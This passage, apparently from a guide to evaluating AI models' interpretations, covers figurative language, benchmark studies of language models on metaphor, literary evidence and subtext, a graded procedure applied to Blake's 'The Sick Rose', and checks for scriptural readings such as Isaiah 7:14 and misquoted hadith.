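The researchers came up with these reasons afterward, and they found none for another 26 disagreements. Still, few of these examples look like clear mistakes. Whether "near" is a metaphor in "the very near future" hardly matters to someone explaining a review. But a critic who takes the "dark" horror film to be only dimly lit, or only grim, has probably missed half of the description. The evaluator should ask whether the model's reading depends on the disputed phrase before counting a disagreement as an error.

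### A graded procedure for figures

Once the evaluator knows that a passage is figurative, the kind of figure determines how much latitude to allow.

| Figure | Example | Acceptable readings | Typical error | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idiom | "He was burned up" | usually one | taking it literally or reviving a dead image | a dictionary, from the right period if possible |
| Conventional metaphor | "Sally is a block of ice" | a few close paraphrases | carrying over extra properties | would the speaker accept the paraphrase? |
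| Novel metaphor | "Juliet is the sun" | a central point and an open list of others | listing facts about the sun | does each point connect with the surrounding words? |
| Irony | the opening of *Pride and Prejudice* | narrow on the attitude, wider on its target | taking it at face value or just adding "not" | speaker, situation and what follows |
| Symbol | Blake's worm | several, sometimes incompatible | finding one everywhere, or allowing only one meaning | does the text give the object unusual weight? |

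Davidson notes that "He was burned up" now suggests only that he was very angry, although people may once have pictured smoke coming out of his ears. A model that finds fire imagery in the phrase is overreading it, unless the writer has revived the image, for example by having someone else reach for a bucket of water.

It is easy to read too much into a conventional metaphor. Ice is transparent, brittle and liable to melt, but "Sally is a block of ice" doesn't by itself suggest that Sally is easy to see through. If the story later has her "thaw", melting becomes relevant.

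A novel metaphor permits more interpretation, provided that something in the text supports each addition. Romeo goes on to mention the moon, which supports Cavell's remark about it, but nothing supports the remark that the sun is very old. The additions should also concern the subject the metaphor describes, so an explanation of Romeo's line should tell the reader about Juliet, not the sun. Reversing a metaphor can change its point completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts calling money blood, because it gives life by circulating, with calling blood money, because people can obtain precious things by shedding it.

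Irony doesn't fit easily between novel metaphor and symbol, because a reader who mistakes the speaker's attitude has usually misread the whole remark. Robert Fogelin, whose theory the encyclopaedia describes, thinks listeners correct an ironic remark by reversing it, but that the kind of reversal varies. Jane Austen begins *Pride and Prejudice* by calling it "a truth universally acknowledged" that a rich single man must want a wife. Adding "not" would make the sentence mean that rich single men don't want wives, which isn't Austen's point. The next sentence shows that the neighbours are the ones who want something, since they regard such a man as the "rightful property" of one of their daughters.

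Symbols are harder to spot because a symbolic sentence can be literally true in the story. In Blake's poem, a worm really is destroying the rose, so nothing in the wording forces the reader to look for another sense. Davidson discusses a similar case, T. S. Eliot's "The Hippopotamus", which describes the animal resting in the mud and the True Church collecting its dividends. Eliot never calls the Church a hippopotamus, but readers compare them anyway. Davidson thinks it would be pointless to look for a word with a second meaning in the poem.

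The evaluator needs some sign that an object matters beyond its part in the plot, such as repetition, a prominent position or odd description. Blake gives his worm a "dark secret love", which is odd enough to suggest a symbol. An umbrella that a character opens once in the rain probably has no symbolic meaning. Some traditions, including scriptural allegory, have their own rules about what stands for what.

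### What models' scores on figurative language measure

High scores on metaphor tests can come from easy test items. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) gave seven open models pairs of sentences from five datasets and asked whether the second followed from the first. For example, "She remembers everything, no matter how insignificant" should follow from "Her mind is a steel trap". They then had another model, Command R+, rewrite the metaphorical sentences literally, and repeated the test. If metaphor was the main difficulty, the models should have done better on the literal versions.

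The literal versions were harder for the best model, Qwen2.5-72B. Its accuracy fell on all five datasets, from 95.0% to 87.6% on IMPLI but only from 87.5% to 86.7% on FLUTE. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri attribute this largely to shared wording. Many of the original pairs in four of the datasets were made by changing a few words, so a model could often succeed by noticing how similar the sentences were. Turning one sentence into the other took about 12 single-character edits on average in IMPLI's original pairs and 35 in the literal versions.

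They conclude that surface features influence the models more than metaphor does. That is plausible, but the evidence has weaknesses. On Meta4XNLI, the only dataset of naturally written text, the sentences in a pair were about 101 edits apart, yet Qwen scored 90.5%, higher than on two datasets with much closer pairs. Some of the literal versions were also faulty. Command R+ rewrote a designer's "muse" as a woman who "worked as a model", and Qwen was marked wrong for correctly saying that this didn't make her a muse.

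These models are old now, but the result suggests a precaution. Anyone using a model to check paraphrases can try the same reading in different words. A checker that accepts "Juliet shines like the sun", which repeats Romeo's noun, but rejects "He comes alive when he sees her" may be matching words.

Averages can hide mistakes about individual lines. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had 211 students and several models rate 240 sentences. The sentences were conventional, idiomatic, emotional, funny, sarcastic or in Gen Z slang. Half were altered versions that lacked the intended effect, such as "eat the bullet" for "bite the bullet". Raters answered 40 questions about each sentence on a scale from 1 to 10, including whether it was sarcastic or sentimental. Each student rated about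 32 sentences.

Bollepally and colleagues first compared the average ratings in each category. GPT-4 had the highest overall correlation with the students, at 0.76 with the more detailed of two prompts. The researchers then compared individual sentences, testing whether those that the students rated alike also received similar ratings from the model. This correlation was 0.64 for GPT-4, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 between two groups of students on the unaltered sentences. Larger models were not consistently closer to the students. Across three Gemma models of increasing size, the sentence-level correlation for emotional language fell from 0.70 to 0.31, although the largest did well on sarcasm, at 0.71.

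Bollepally and colleagues suggest that people and models may reach similar judgments through different representations. Their experiment can't show this directly, because both comparisons use ratings rather than the models' internal representations. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that averaging ratings across a whole category cancels out disagreements about single sentences. The study also had no separate category for metaphor, and it presented the sentences without context, which makes sarcasm especially hard to judge. To find out whether a model understands irony in a novel, an evaluator should therefore check its readings of particular passages, with the surrounding text included.

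Recognising a good reading of a figure of speech is also different from handling the figure well. *Beyond Reproduction* (Zhang, Eger and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on both. For comprehension, the models judged 299 claims about passages from eleven classic English novels as true or false. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 overall, but only from about 0.42 to 0.60 on the 53 hardest claims, where at least two human labels had differed from the rest. Some of the "wrong" answers on those claims may therefore be defensible.

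For the second task, the models translated passages containing metaphors, wordplay and other difficult phrases into Chinese. Another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, classified how each translation handled them. A *creative shift* departs from the literal wording in a way that works in the new language. The score was

*S* = (*C* − *U*) / *N*,

where *C* is the number of creative shifts, *U* the number of unacceptable translations and *N* the number of difficult phrases. A translator who handled ten phrases with four creative shifts, two failures and four sound literal versions would score 0.2.

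Human translations scored 0.246. The best model, Mistral-Large, reached 0.167, and only two others ever exceeded 0.1, even with prompts that encouraged creativity. Qwen's labels had an F1 of only 0.71 against human labels, but human annotators found a similar gap in a smaller sample. They rated 21% of the phrases in human Chinese translations both highly acceptable and highly creative, compared with 2% for the top three models. In Dutch, the human translations were again more creative, but the models' translations were more often highly acceptable (40% against 32%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the age of some of the Dutch translations may explain this.

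Models with better comprehension scores tended to translate more creatively, but the correlation across all 23 models was only 0.278. A model with a low creativity score may still have understood the metaphors, because the score gives no credit for a literal translation that works. A word-for-word Chinese translation of "Juliet is the sun" might lose very little and would still earn zero. The comprehension test can overstate understanding, since a model can agree that Juliet brings Romeo warmth without being able to come up with that reading itself. To find out whether it can, an evaluator has to ask the model to explain the line and mark the explanation.

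## Weighing the evidence for a literary interpretation

After checking the quotations, an evaluator must weigh the evidence for the readings that rest on them. This may be easier than it sounds, because two critics who disagree about a poem's meaning may still agree that one of them has argued the case badly. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, base a proposal for testing language models on that observation, but add that researchers still need to find out how reliable such judgments are.

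### The procedure

These steps apply Føllesdal's idea of a reading as a hypothesis to a single claim in a model's output:

1. State the interpretation so that something in the text could count against it.
2. List the passages that support it, starting with those the model cites.
3. Write down what links each passage to the claim.
4. Search the text for passages against it.
5. Compare it with the best rival reading.
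6. Grade it as well supported, possible, weak or refuted.

The first step removes much of the vagueness. "The poem explores the dark side of love" fits almost anything the poem might contain. "This love is destructive because it is hidden" is riskier, because a hidden love in the poem that did no harm would count against it. If the new wording changes what the model claimed, the evaluator should record both versions and state which one the grade applies to.

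Hershcovich and colleagues call the link in the third step a *warrant*, the reason a piece of evidence supports a claim. People often leave it out because it seems obvious. Blake calls the worm's love "secret", but this supports the secrecy reading only if the adjective helps explain the harm. In "A drunk driver hit him", the adjective suggests a cause, but in "A red-haired driver hit him" it doesn't.

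An answer that argues for a reading will often omit the passages against it, so the evaluator has to look for them separately. This means rereading every line of a short poem, or searching a novel for other scenes with the same character or object and reading the ending. The rival reading in the fifth step should be strong, since showing that secrecy is a better reading than Portugal proves very little.

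The grades mean the following:

- *Well supported*: several passages support the reading through links that the interpretive frame accepts, it explains something that the best rival doesn't, and there is a reasonable answer to the passages against it.
- *Possible*: the reading has real support, but a rival explains the same passages about as well.
- *Weak*: the support depends on a doubtful link, or would help many other readings just as much.
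- *Refuted*: the text or an established fact contradicts the reading, which therefore loses its Interpretive label.

### Secrecy and venereal disease

The two readings of "The Sick Rose" need more precise wording before they are compared with the poem. "The worm stands for secrecy, which spoils love" can become "This love is destructive because it is hidden." "The poem is about venereal disease" can become "The rose's sickness is an infection caught through sex." The table lists Blake's words beside each claim.

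| Words in the poem | Secrecy | Venereal disease |
|---|---|---|
| "thou art sick" | no particular link | fits, though a worm-eaten rose is sick anyway |
| "invisible", "in the night" | the worm hides | an infection can spread unseen |
| "the howling storm" | little link, unless the storm hides the worm | no clear link |
| "Has found out thy bed" | counts against: the harm follows a discovery | suggests sex, but not disease |
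| "Of crimson joy" | counts against, if the joy was also hidden | suggests sex, but not disease |
| "his dark secret love / Does thy life destroy" | strong link: the secret love does the destroying | fits, but Blake names love as the cause |

The best evidence for secrecy is the grammar of the last two lines, where the subject of "destroy" is the worm's "dark secret love". The worm is also invisible and flies at night. That is a lot of concealment for eight lines, so "secret" is probably more than a passing description. Blake's revisions give a little more support, because he kept the word "secret" when he changed the worm's sex. Banerjee (2016), in *‘If she passes the flower of her age . . .’*, notes that the notebook version has "her secret love" where the published poem has "his".

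The main difficulty is the phrase "found out". 瀬名波 quotes an account of the critic Harold Bloom's reading, which points out that the bed is already "of crimson joy" before the worm finds it. So the rose seems to have had a private pleasure that did her no harm until somebody discovered it. A defender can answer that the poem has two secrets, the rose's and the worm's, and that Blake blames only the worm's for her destruction. This answer seems good enough because it relies on the poem's wording and needs no extra assumption.

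The reading of the worm as death is a strong rival. Tearle supports it by pointing out that the destruction is still going on, as decay does. But a guilty secret or an infection can also do its damage slowly, so the present tense doesn't favour any of the three readings. The death reading also does little to explain the word "secret". The secrecy reading is therefore well supported in its sharper form. Its original wording is slightly worse, because Blake gives the worm a secret love, which is different from making the worm a symbol of secrecy.

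The disease reading looks stronger today than it should. To a modern reader, an invisible living thing that makes its host sick is obviously a germ. Antoni van Leeuwenhoek had seen microscopic creatures more than a century before Blake wrote, but people weren't convinced that they cause disease until Robert Koch's work on anthrax late in the nineteenth century. A reader in 1794 could still have thought of venereal disease, since everyone knew how people caught it, but the word "invisible" would have been a weaker hint.

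Blake's "London", in the same collection, is stronger evidence for the disease reading. In its last stanza a young prostitute's curse "blights with plagues the Marriage hearse", and many critics take the plagues to be venereal. The subject was therefore probably on Blake's mind, but "The Sick Rose" mentions neither a prostitute nor plagues.

The best alternative to the disease reading is the broader sexual reading that Eco's conditions also favoured. Banerjee describes a young woman whose lover keeps his love a "dark secret", which accounts for the bed, the joy, the secrecy and the ruin. The disease reading could add only an explanation for "sick", and the worm already explains that word. Banerjee mentions a "venereal 'worm'" but blames something worse, the religious law that treats desire as sin. The disease reading is possible, but a model overstates it by presenting it as what the poem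 is about.

Another evaluator might think that "found out" weakens the secrecy reading more and call that reading only possible. With a table like the one above, the two evaluators could at least see which line they disagree about.

### Evidence that gives no real support

A quotation can be accurate but irrelevant to the claim it is meant to support. A model might argue that the worm in Blake's "The Sick Rose" stands for secrecy because it flies "In the howling storm". The claim would pass a check on quotations because those words are in the poem, but howling does not suggest secrecy.

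Thai and Iyyer (2025) give a subtler example in *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*. They gave models a whole novel and an excerpt of literary criticism with a quotation removed, and asked for the missing quotation. In one excerpt, a critic argues that Roger Chillingworth, the wronged husband in *The Scarlet Letter*, belongs to melodrama. The critic had quoted the moment when Chillingworth recognises his wife and "a writhing horror" twists across his face. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1 all chose a description of his lined face and uneven shoulders instead. That passage describes the right man but is not very melodramatic. A human reader doing the same task had considered it but rejected it because the other passage fitted "melodrama" better.

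Some readings are so general that they would fit almost any text. "The poem reveals the fragility of beauty" is true of "The Sick Rose", but also of Robert Herrick's "Gather ye rosebuds while ye may" and most other poems that mention flowers. The evaluator can test for this by applying the sentence to another poem. If it still fits, Blake's words give it little support, and the grade should be weak even though the sentence isn't false.

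Interpreters can also easily assign a symbol a meaning by association. 瀬名波 looks up the colours of Blake's illustrated plate in a dictionary of symbols, where blue suggests melancholy, red suggests fire, blood and love, and violet, their mixture, suggests mourning. But mourning plays hardly any part in the article's argument that the poem is about solitary pleasure. The article also lists seven dictionary senses of "worm", from the serpent of the Bible to a mad whim, which is enough for an interpreter to find one that suits almost any reading.

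An author's own usage is a better guide than a dictionary of symbols, though it may not be consistent. Banerjee compares the invisible worm in Blake's "The Sick Rose" with a worm in his *Visions of the Daughters of Albion* that makes fruit sweeter. Shared images do not prove a shared meaning either. The critic Michael Srigley connected "The Sick Rose" with Edmund Spenser and the physician Paracelsus, who both wrote about demons and thwarted desire. Banerjee objects that they held opposite views of desire, since Spenser admired the knight who resists it and Paracelsus thought repressing it had diabolical results.

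Finally, a model may repeat a critic's reading as if it had worked it out from the text. Suppose it remarks that the rose's bed was "of crimson joy" before the worm arrived. The remark is correct and useful, but Bloom made it first, and the model's training data may well have included it. A student who knows Bloom's essay might think a second reader has independently confirmed the point, when the model may only be repeating it.

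### Testing models on unpublished stories

If someone only wants a sound reading of Blake, it may not matter much whether a model recalled it or worked it out, but the difference matters a great deal for predicting how the model will interpret a new poem. One easy test is to alter a familiar text. If "dark secret love" becomes "bright open love" and the model's reading is still that secrecy destroys the rose, the model is relying on memory. A more thorough test uses a text that no critic has discussed.

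*Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 25 short stories that nine experienced writers had never put online. To check that the stories were unfamiliar, the researchers used *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A small Llama model scored between 9.2 and 21.6 on the stories, but only 1.3 on the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, which was in its training data.

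GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B each summarised the stories, and the writers rated the summaries of their own work from 1 to 4 on several qualities. This is how often each model earned full marks for faithfulness and for analysis of the story's themes:

| Model | Faithfulness | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44% | 56% |
| Claude 2.1 | 30% | 43% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8% | 20% |

Seven of the writers also marked individual errors. They found 104 interpretations that the story did not support and 104 factual mistakes. Even the summaries with full marks for analysis contained an average of 1.22 unsupported interpretations. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the writers gave such high marks because they were impressed to see any analysis at all.

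Some of the models' errors came from overlooking evidence against a reading. In one story, the narrator claims to want a "small, normal life" and says that the girl he has met is just like him, but he adds that she loves travelling. GPT-4 took his word for it and reported that the two share a desire for a simple life, although her love of travel suggests otherwise. All three models scored lower on stories with unreliable narrators. The models also missed hints. In another story, "The cold settled into me" means that the narrator has died on a mountain, but a summary said that the narrator had decided to stay at the summit.

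Asking the writers to judge had a drawback, because it made the author's intention the standard. A summary could earn full marks for analysis only if it touched on something the writer had hoped to communicate. Hirsch would accept this standard, but Eco or Fish might not. At least one writer looked beyond it and praised a summary for analysis that "even I—the writer—hadn't done".

The researchers ran these models between December 2023 and January 2024, so the scores are nearly three years old, but they still circulate as if they were current. *Can AI Understand Literature?* (Young, 2026), an article for Columbia's engineering school, calls the models "state-of-the-art" and quotes Subbiah comparing the best one to a coin flip. That was a fair description of GPT-4 in 2023, but it isn't good evidence about the models people use now. The method remains more useful than the scores, although an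 evaluator needs new stories each time in case the old ones have leaked into training data.

### Finding the critic's evidence

Thai and Iyyer's missing-quotation task covers the second and third steps of the procedure, finding a passage and seeing how it supports a claim. It has 292 examples from seven novels, including *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the critic's quotation in 64.7% of them, and DeepSeek-R1, the best model with downloadable weights, found it in 29.1%.

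The comparison with people is much weaker than it looks. One of the paper's two authors, who has a degree in English literature, attempted 40 of the examples and got 22 right, or 55.0% (the abstract gives 50%). Gemini got 25 of the same 40 right, or 62.5%, and a difference of three could easily be chance. Gemini was faster, taking about 45 seconds per passage compared with the author's 12 minutes.

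Two features of the test may have helped the models. The models tended to return passages that were too long, and a longer passage is more likely to include the right words. Gemini's passages averaged three times the length of the real quotation, compared with about twice for the human reader's. The novels are also famous. Thai and Iyyer identified examples that GPT-4 could partly solve without seeing the novel but did not automatically remove them, so some of the models' success may come from memory.

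The scoring could also be too strict. One critic of *Frankenstein* discusses Elizabeth's speech in defence of Justine, a servant on trial for murder, and the jury's response to it. The human reader and Gemini both chose the sentence describing the public's reaction to the speech, which seems an excellent choice. But the critic had quoted Frankenstein's remark that he did not notice the bad weather, as evidence of his self-absorption, so both answers counted as wrong. Thai and Iyyer acknowledge that several passages may support the same claim, so the test measures whether a model picks the critic's evidence, which isn't always the same as picking good evidence.

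### Can multiple choice test interpretation?

The same problem is more serious in a test with fixed options. In *KRISTEVA*, Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) made 1,331 multiple-choice questions from 49 student essays that had received marks of at least 80% in a university course on classical literature. The questions cover eleven tasks, from locating a stylistic feature in a passage to explaining how it connects with the work's historical background. GPT-4o extracted the correct answers from the essays, and o1-preview wrote wrong options for seven of the tasks.

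The nineteen models scored between 49.7% and 69.7%, where guessing would score about 25%. Phi-4, a fairly small model, scored highest. Sui and colleagues report that people beat the models on ten of the eleven tasks, but they compare the best of three PhD students on each task with the best model on that task. The students' average over the whole test was 65.6%, below Phi-4's score. Their average on each task beats the best model on only three tasks and ties on a fourth. The students also answered only a small sample of the questions.

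The students' results are better evidence about the format than about the models. In one task, they had to choose which of several stylistic features matters most in a passage. One student got 75% of these questions right and the other two got none. Those two were doctoral students in the humanities, and they probably had some idea which features matter but disagreed with the undergraduate whose essay supplied the answer.

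Multiple choice can still test whether a model recognises a bad reading. The course instructor checked that each correct answer left room for three less reasonable ones, which is a sensible way to handle questions with no single truth. The wrong options must be clearly worse than the correct one but still plausible. If a question about the meaning of Blake's worm offered secrecy, death and venereal disease, it would have no fair answer key, because each is a defensible reading. Offering a computer worm as a wrong option would make the question too easy.

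Multiple-choice questions also supply the reading, so a model never has to think of one or defend it. Sui and colleagues plan to add open-ended questions. They also worry that wrong options written by a model may be easier for other models to reject. The best model scored higher on every task with model-written options than on any task without them. But the students' averages follow the same pattern, so those tasks may be easier for everyone. A better use of multiple choice might be to give the model a reading and ask which of four passages counts against it, because critics who reject the reading could still agree on the answer.

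The models tested in *KRISTEVA* date from 2024 or earlier, and those tested by Thai and Iyyer from spring 2025 or earlier, so neither set of scores should be used to rank people against current models. Among 2026 results, the LALA benchmark is more informative because its models had to write their own answers. Their low literary scores suggest that explaining a text is still difficult for models, though LALA and *KRISTEVA* are too different to compare directly.

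### Making a model revise its reading

In September 2026, Hershcovich and colleagues proposed tasks in which a later passage can challenge an earlier reading. Evaluators would compare a model's readings of a passage when it is given the passage alone, the full text, or the passage plus related material from a search. Scholars would then raise objections and see what the model changes.

*Great Expectations* shows how this could work. Pip, a poor boy, receives money from an unknown benefactor and assumes it comes from the rich Miss Havisham. A model given only the early chapters could reasonably infer the same. Much later, a convict called Magwitch reveals that the money was his. The model should then drop the claim that Miss Havisham paid for Pip's education, but it can keep the claim that Pip sees her as a fairy godmother, because his mistake doesn't make that untrue. The novel's ending is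 already in every large model's training data, so a real test would need an unpublished story.

Hershcovich and colleagues warn that a model can become so compliant that it abandons a good interpretation whenever someone challenges it. An evaluator should therefore include some bad objections in the test. For example, someone might object that the worm in "The Sick Rose" can't be hiding because the speaker knows about it. A good answer would keep the secrecy reading and point out that Blake nevertheless calls the worm "invisible".

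Hershcovich and colleagues propose that scholars judge each answer separately on three questions: whether it contains errors such as invented evidence, how well the evidence supports the reading, and how plausible the reading is. Their example is Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore", in which the narrator compares an old woman's arrival in Copenhagen to entering the "new Jerusalem". One reader might connect this with her approaching death, and another with the comedy of a practical woman inspecting heaven. Both readings can be right, so each needs its own grade, and their probabilities shouldn't have to add up to one.

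The paper also asks for each answer to record what might change the reading, which repeats the first step of the procedure. It advises against a rigid form, because a model could earn marks by filling in every box at length. The paper proposes the tasks but reports no trial of them, and it says detailed feedback from scholars will probably be expensive.

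## Judging interpretations of scripture

The story of the young Abraham smashing his father's idols comes from the midrash, a body of rabbinic commentary that fills in the childhood that Genesis leaves out. The Quran has its own version. A model that places the story in Genesis makes the same kind of mistake as one that adds a third stanza to "The Sick Rose". If it attributes the story to the midrash, it is correct, and many Jewish readers would consider the story part of understanding Abraham. An evaluator of religious readings therefore needs to know what each tradition allows an interpreter to add, and on what authority.

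### What an interpreter may add

Religious traditions resemble Fish's interpretive communities, except that many of them have written down their rules. Jewish interpreters distinguish the plain sense of a verse (*peshat*), what the words mean in context, from its homiletic sense (*derash*). Rabbis found homiletic senses by linking distant verses, filling gaps or dwelling on an odd expression. A rule in the Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and debate, is that a verse never loses its plain sense, so a homily adds to that sense without cancelling it. For example, "eye for eye" in Exodus means retaliation on its face, but the rabbis took it to require payment for the injury, and Jewish law follows them. A model would be right to give payment as the Jewish legal reading, but wrong to claim that the Hebrew word for "eye" means money.

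Medieval Christian scholars read scripture in three spiritual senses as well as the literal one. The allegorical sense concerns Christ and the Church, the moral sense concerns how to live, and the anagogical sense concerns the life to come. In the standard example, Jerusalem is literally a city, allegorically the Church, morally the human soul and anagogically heaven. Thomas Aquinas held that only the literal sense could support an argument about doctrine, though an allegory might illustrate a belief. Protestant reformers mostly distrusted allegory, so an allegorical reading that suits a question about medieval Catholic exegesis may be out of place in an answer for a Calvinist.

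Commentary on the Quran can be transmitted or reasoned. Transmitted commentary explains a verse through other verses, *hadith* (reports of what Muhammad said and did) and statements by the earliest Muslims. Verse 2:187, for instance, allows people to eat on the nights of Ramadan until they can tell a white thread from a black one. According to a hadith, one man put two threads under his pillow, and Muhammad explained that the verse meant daylight and darkness. An evaluator checks this explanation by looking up the hadith and how scholars rate its reliability.

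In reasoned commentary, the commentator argues from grammar, theology and their own judgment. Some theologians read God's "hand" in the Quran as God's power, because they held that God has no body. An evaluator can judge such a reading by weighing the argument for it. Muslim scholars disagree about how much of such reasoning to allow, and those who accept it generally expect the commentator to know Arabic and the transmitted reports well.

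The four main Sunni schools of Islamic law (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali) recognise one another as valid even where their rulings differ. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of praying the five daily prayers in a group. Shafi'i jurists consider this a duty of the community as a whole, Hanbali jurists consider it a duty of each individual, and Maliki jurists only recommend it.

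### Isaiah 7:14

In Isaiah 7, King Ahaz of Judah fears two neighbouring kings who have allied against him, and the prophet offers him a sign. A young woman will have a son and name him Immanuel, "God is with us". Before the boy is old enough to choose good over evil, the two kings' lands will lie deserted. Christians have long read the verse as a prophecy of the birth of Jesus, a reading Jews have long disputed. A model's explanation of the verse can easily mix several kinds of claim.

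The Hebrew word for the woman is *almah*, which means a young woman. Whether it also implies virginity is disputed. Outreach Judaism's *How do Missionaries Paint the Virgin Birth Into the Mouth of Rashi?*, a page written against Christian missionaries, argues that only another word, *betulah*, conveys virginity with certainty. Christians often reply that people would have presumed an unmarried *almah* to be a virgin, and that *betulah* isn't decisive either, since in the Book of Joel a *betulah* mourns the husband of her youth.

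The Jewish translators who put Isaiah into Greek before the time of Jesus chose *parthenos*, which usually means "virgin", though the Greek Genesis also uses it for Dinah after a man has raped her. The Gospel of Matthew quotes the verse with *parthenos* and applies it to Mary and Jesus. An evaluator can confirm that Matthew uses the verse this way without deciding whether Isaiah had Jesus in mind.

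Jewish and Christian interpreters then read the verse differently. Rashi, an eleventh-century French rabbi, takes the woman to be Isaiah's wife. Difa3iat's *Isaiah 7:14 does not prophesy a virgin birth!*, a Christian apologetic page whose title states the objection it answers, argues that Matthew had good reason to cite the verse when it is read with the rest of chapters 7 to 11. Those chapters later promise a child who will sit on David's throne.

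The invented commentary in this case predates chatbots. David Stern's *Jewish New Testament Commentary* cited Rashi as explaining that *almah* in this verse means "virgin". Someone who repeated the claim online was challenged and wrote to Stern. The website Judaism's Answer reproduces Stern's reply, in which he admits that he copied the citation from a 1971 book by Victor Buksbazen without looking up the original. According to Outreach Judaism, the word "virgin" appears nowhere in Rashi's comment on the verse. Both websites are polemical, but readers can check Rashi's commentary themselves. The real comment describes a girl who had never prophesied before and now receives the holy spirit.

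A model that repeats the false citation may have learned it from books like these, but it still attributes to Rashi something he didn't write.

| Claim in a model's answer | Where to check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Hebrew word is *almah* | the Hebrew text | correct |
| *Almah* can only mean a virgin | dictionaries and other uses of the word | overstated |
| The Greek version has *parthenos* | the Greek text | correct |
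| Matthew applies the verse to the birth of Jesus | Matthew 1:22–23 | correct |
| The woman is Isaiah's wife | Isaiah 7–8, Jewish commentaries | interpretation |
| The verse foretells the birth of Jesus | Isaiah 7–11, Matthew, Christian commentaries | interpretation |
| Rashi explains that the woman was a virgin | Rashi on Isaiah 7:14 | fabricated |

### The order of the checks

An evaluator can take any such answer in four steps:

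1. Verify the verse.
2. Verify the authority.
3. Identify the tradition that the question is about.
4. Judge the reading within that tradition.

Verifying the verse means checking its wording, translation and number. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), the overview of a competition on detecting false statements in Arabic answers, points out that an answer can be right on its main point and still give the wrong verse number, quotation or attribution. Some apparent errors are only differences between editions. For example, the verse that begins "For unto us a child is born" is Isaiah 9:6 in most English Bibles but 9:5 in Hebrew ones.

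An AI answer may attribute a statement or reading to the wrong commentator or to the wrong speaker in the text. In *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering*, Ziani (2026) describes an answer that attributed a genuine Quranic prayer to the prophet Hud, although the speaker in verse 7:89 is Shu'ayb. Ziani's detector, a language model trained to flag hallucinations, accepted the answer, probably because a prayer of that kind would suit either prophet.

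These two checks come first because a false authority, like the invented Blake letter, can make a reading look stronger than it is. The biography *Rashi* describes a whole department of Jewish literature as "enigmatical without him", so a false citation of Rashi would be very persuasive. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues, 2025) builds this check into an automatic scorer for essays on Islam. The scorer looks up each reference, marks it confirmed, partially confirmed, unverified or refuted, and deducts points for anything short of confirmed. The trial covered only 50 essay topics and three chatbots, but the four labels would suit a human evaluator too.

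The question often settles which tradition matters. Someone who asks what Isaiah 7:14 means in Judaism should not get Matthew's reading as the answer. If the question names no tradition, the model should state whose reading it is giving.

Someone who judges an interpretation within its tradition can still call it weak. Some Jewish readers have identified Immanuel as Ahaz's son Hezekiah. Rashi rejects this because, according to the Second Book of Kings, Ahaz reigned for sixteen years and Hezekiah succeeded him at twenty-five, so Hezekiah was already nine when his father became king. Anyone defending the identification has to dispute those figures.

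Christian readings face a different difficulty, since a birth some seven centuries later could hardly have reassured Ahaz. Many Christians reply that the sign had two fulfilments, one in Ahaz's time and a greater one in Jesus, which in effect gives the verse a literal and a spiritual sense. An AI answer that presents the Christian reading and addresses this problem deserves a better grade than one that ignores Ahaz. The evaluator does not have to decide which religion is right in either case.

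### Misquoted verses and hadith

Models can make serious errors in quoting sacred texts, the first step in interpreting them. *IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) asked six models 251 questions about Islam in Arabic and told them to cite the Quran and hadith. Experts in Islamic studies then marked each quotation as correct or incorrect.

| Model | Quran quotations | Correct | Hadith quotations | Correct |
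|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 1,104 | 84.06% | 654 | 59.33% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma-2 with document search | 1,634 | 82.01% | 467 | 63.17% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma-2 | 548 | 65.33% | 372 | 38.17% |
| Jais-13B | 151 | 41.72% | 83 | 26.51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 379 | 6.86% | 55 | 1.82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 797 | 4.77% | 564 | 0.53% |

All six models are small and now old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current chatbots. The task's rules also counted wrong vowel marks as mistakes, so some errors may have been slight. But every model did worse on hadith than on the Quran, which Mubarak and colleagues attribute to the hadith collections being far larger and more variable.

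They then held a competition for programs that could find and repair the misquotations. The best program at finding quotations had an F1 score of 90.06%. The best at telling correct quotations from incorrect ones was right 89.82% of the time, compared with 70.00% for accepting every quotation as correct. The best at repairing misquotations scored 68.18%, only slightly more than the 67.52% a program would have scored by labeling every misquotation beyond repair.

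That last figure implies that about two-thirds of the misquotations in the test had no original to restore, so the models apparently invented scripture more often than they garbled it. An evaluator who searches for the closest real verse will nearly always find one, but the model may not have been quoting it.

In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin later let a checker decline to answer. They compared seven model outputs for each misquotation and withheld a verdict when the outputs disagreed too much. By setting aside 44% of the cases, they reached 94% accuracy on the rest. They measured this on the competition's development data because the answers to the final test are not public. Even if the result holds elsewhere, a scholar would still have to check nearly half of the cases.

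### Why one answer key is not enough

Test designers often leave out disputes over interpretation. Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) revised or removed questions with several defensible answers for *HalluTruthQA-4K*, the collection behind the Halluscoring competition. As in Pichler and Pagel's test, the answer key is clear but the debatable cases are missing.

It is also hard to do thoroughly. Ziani found a question in the competition data that asks which verse of the Quran makes fasting obligatory. The answer key accepts only 2:183, which states that God has prescribed fasting for believers. A model answered 2:185, which commands those present in the month of Ramadan to fast. Ziani considers both answers defensible.

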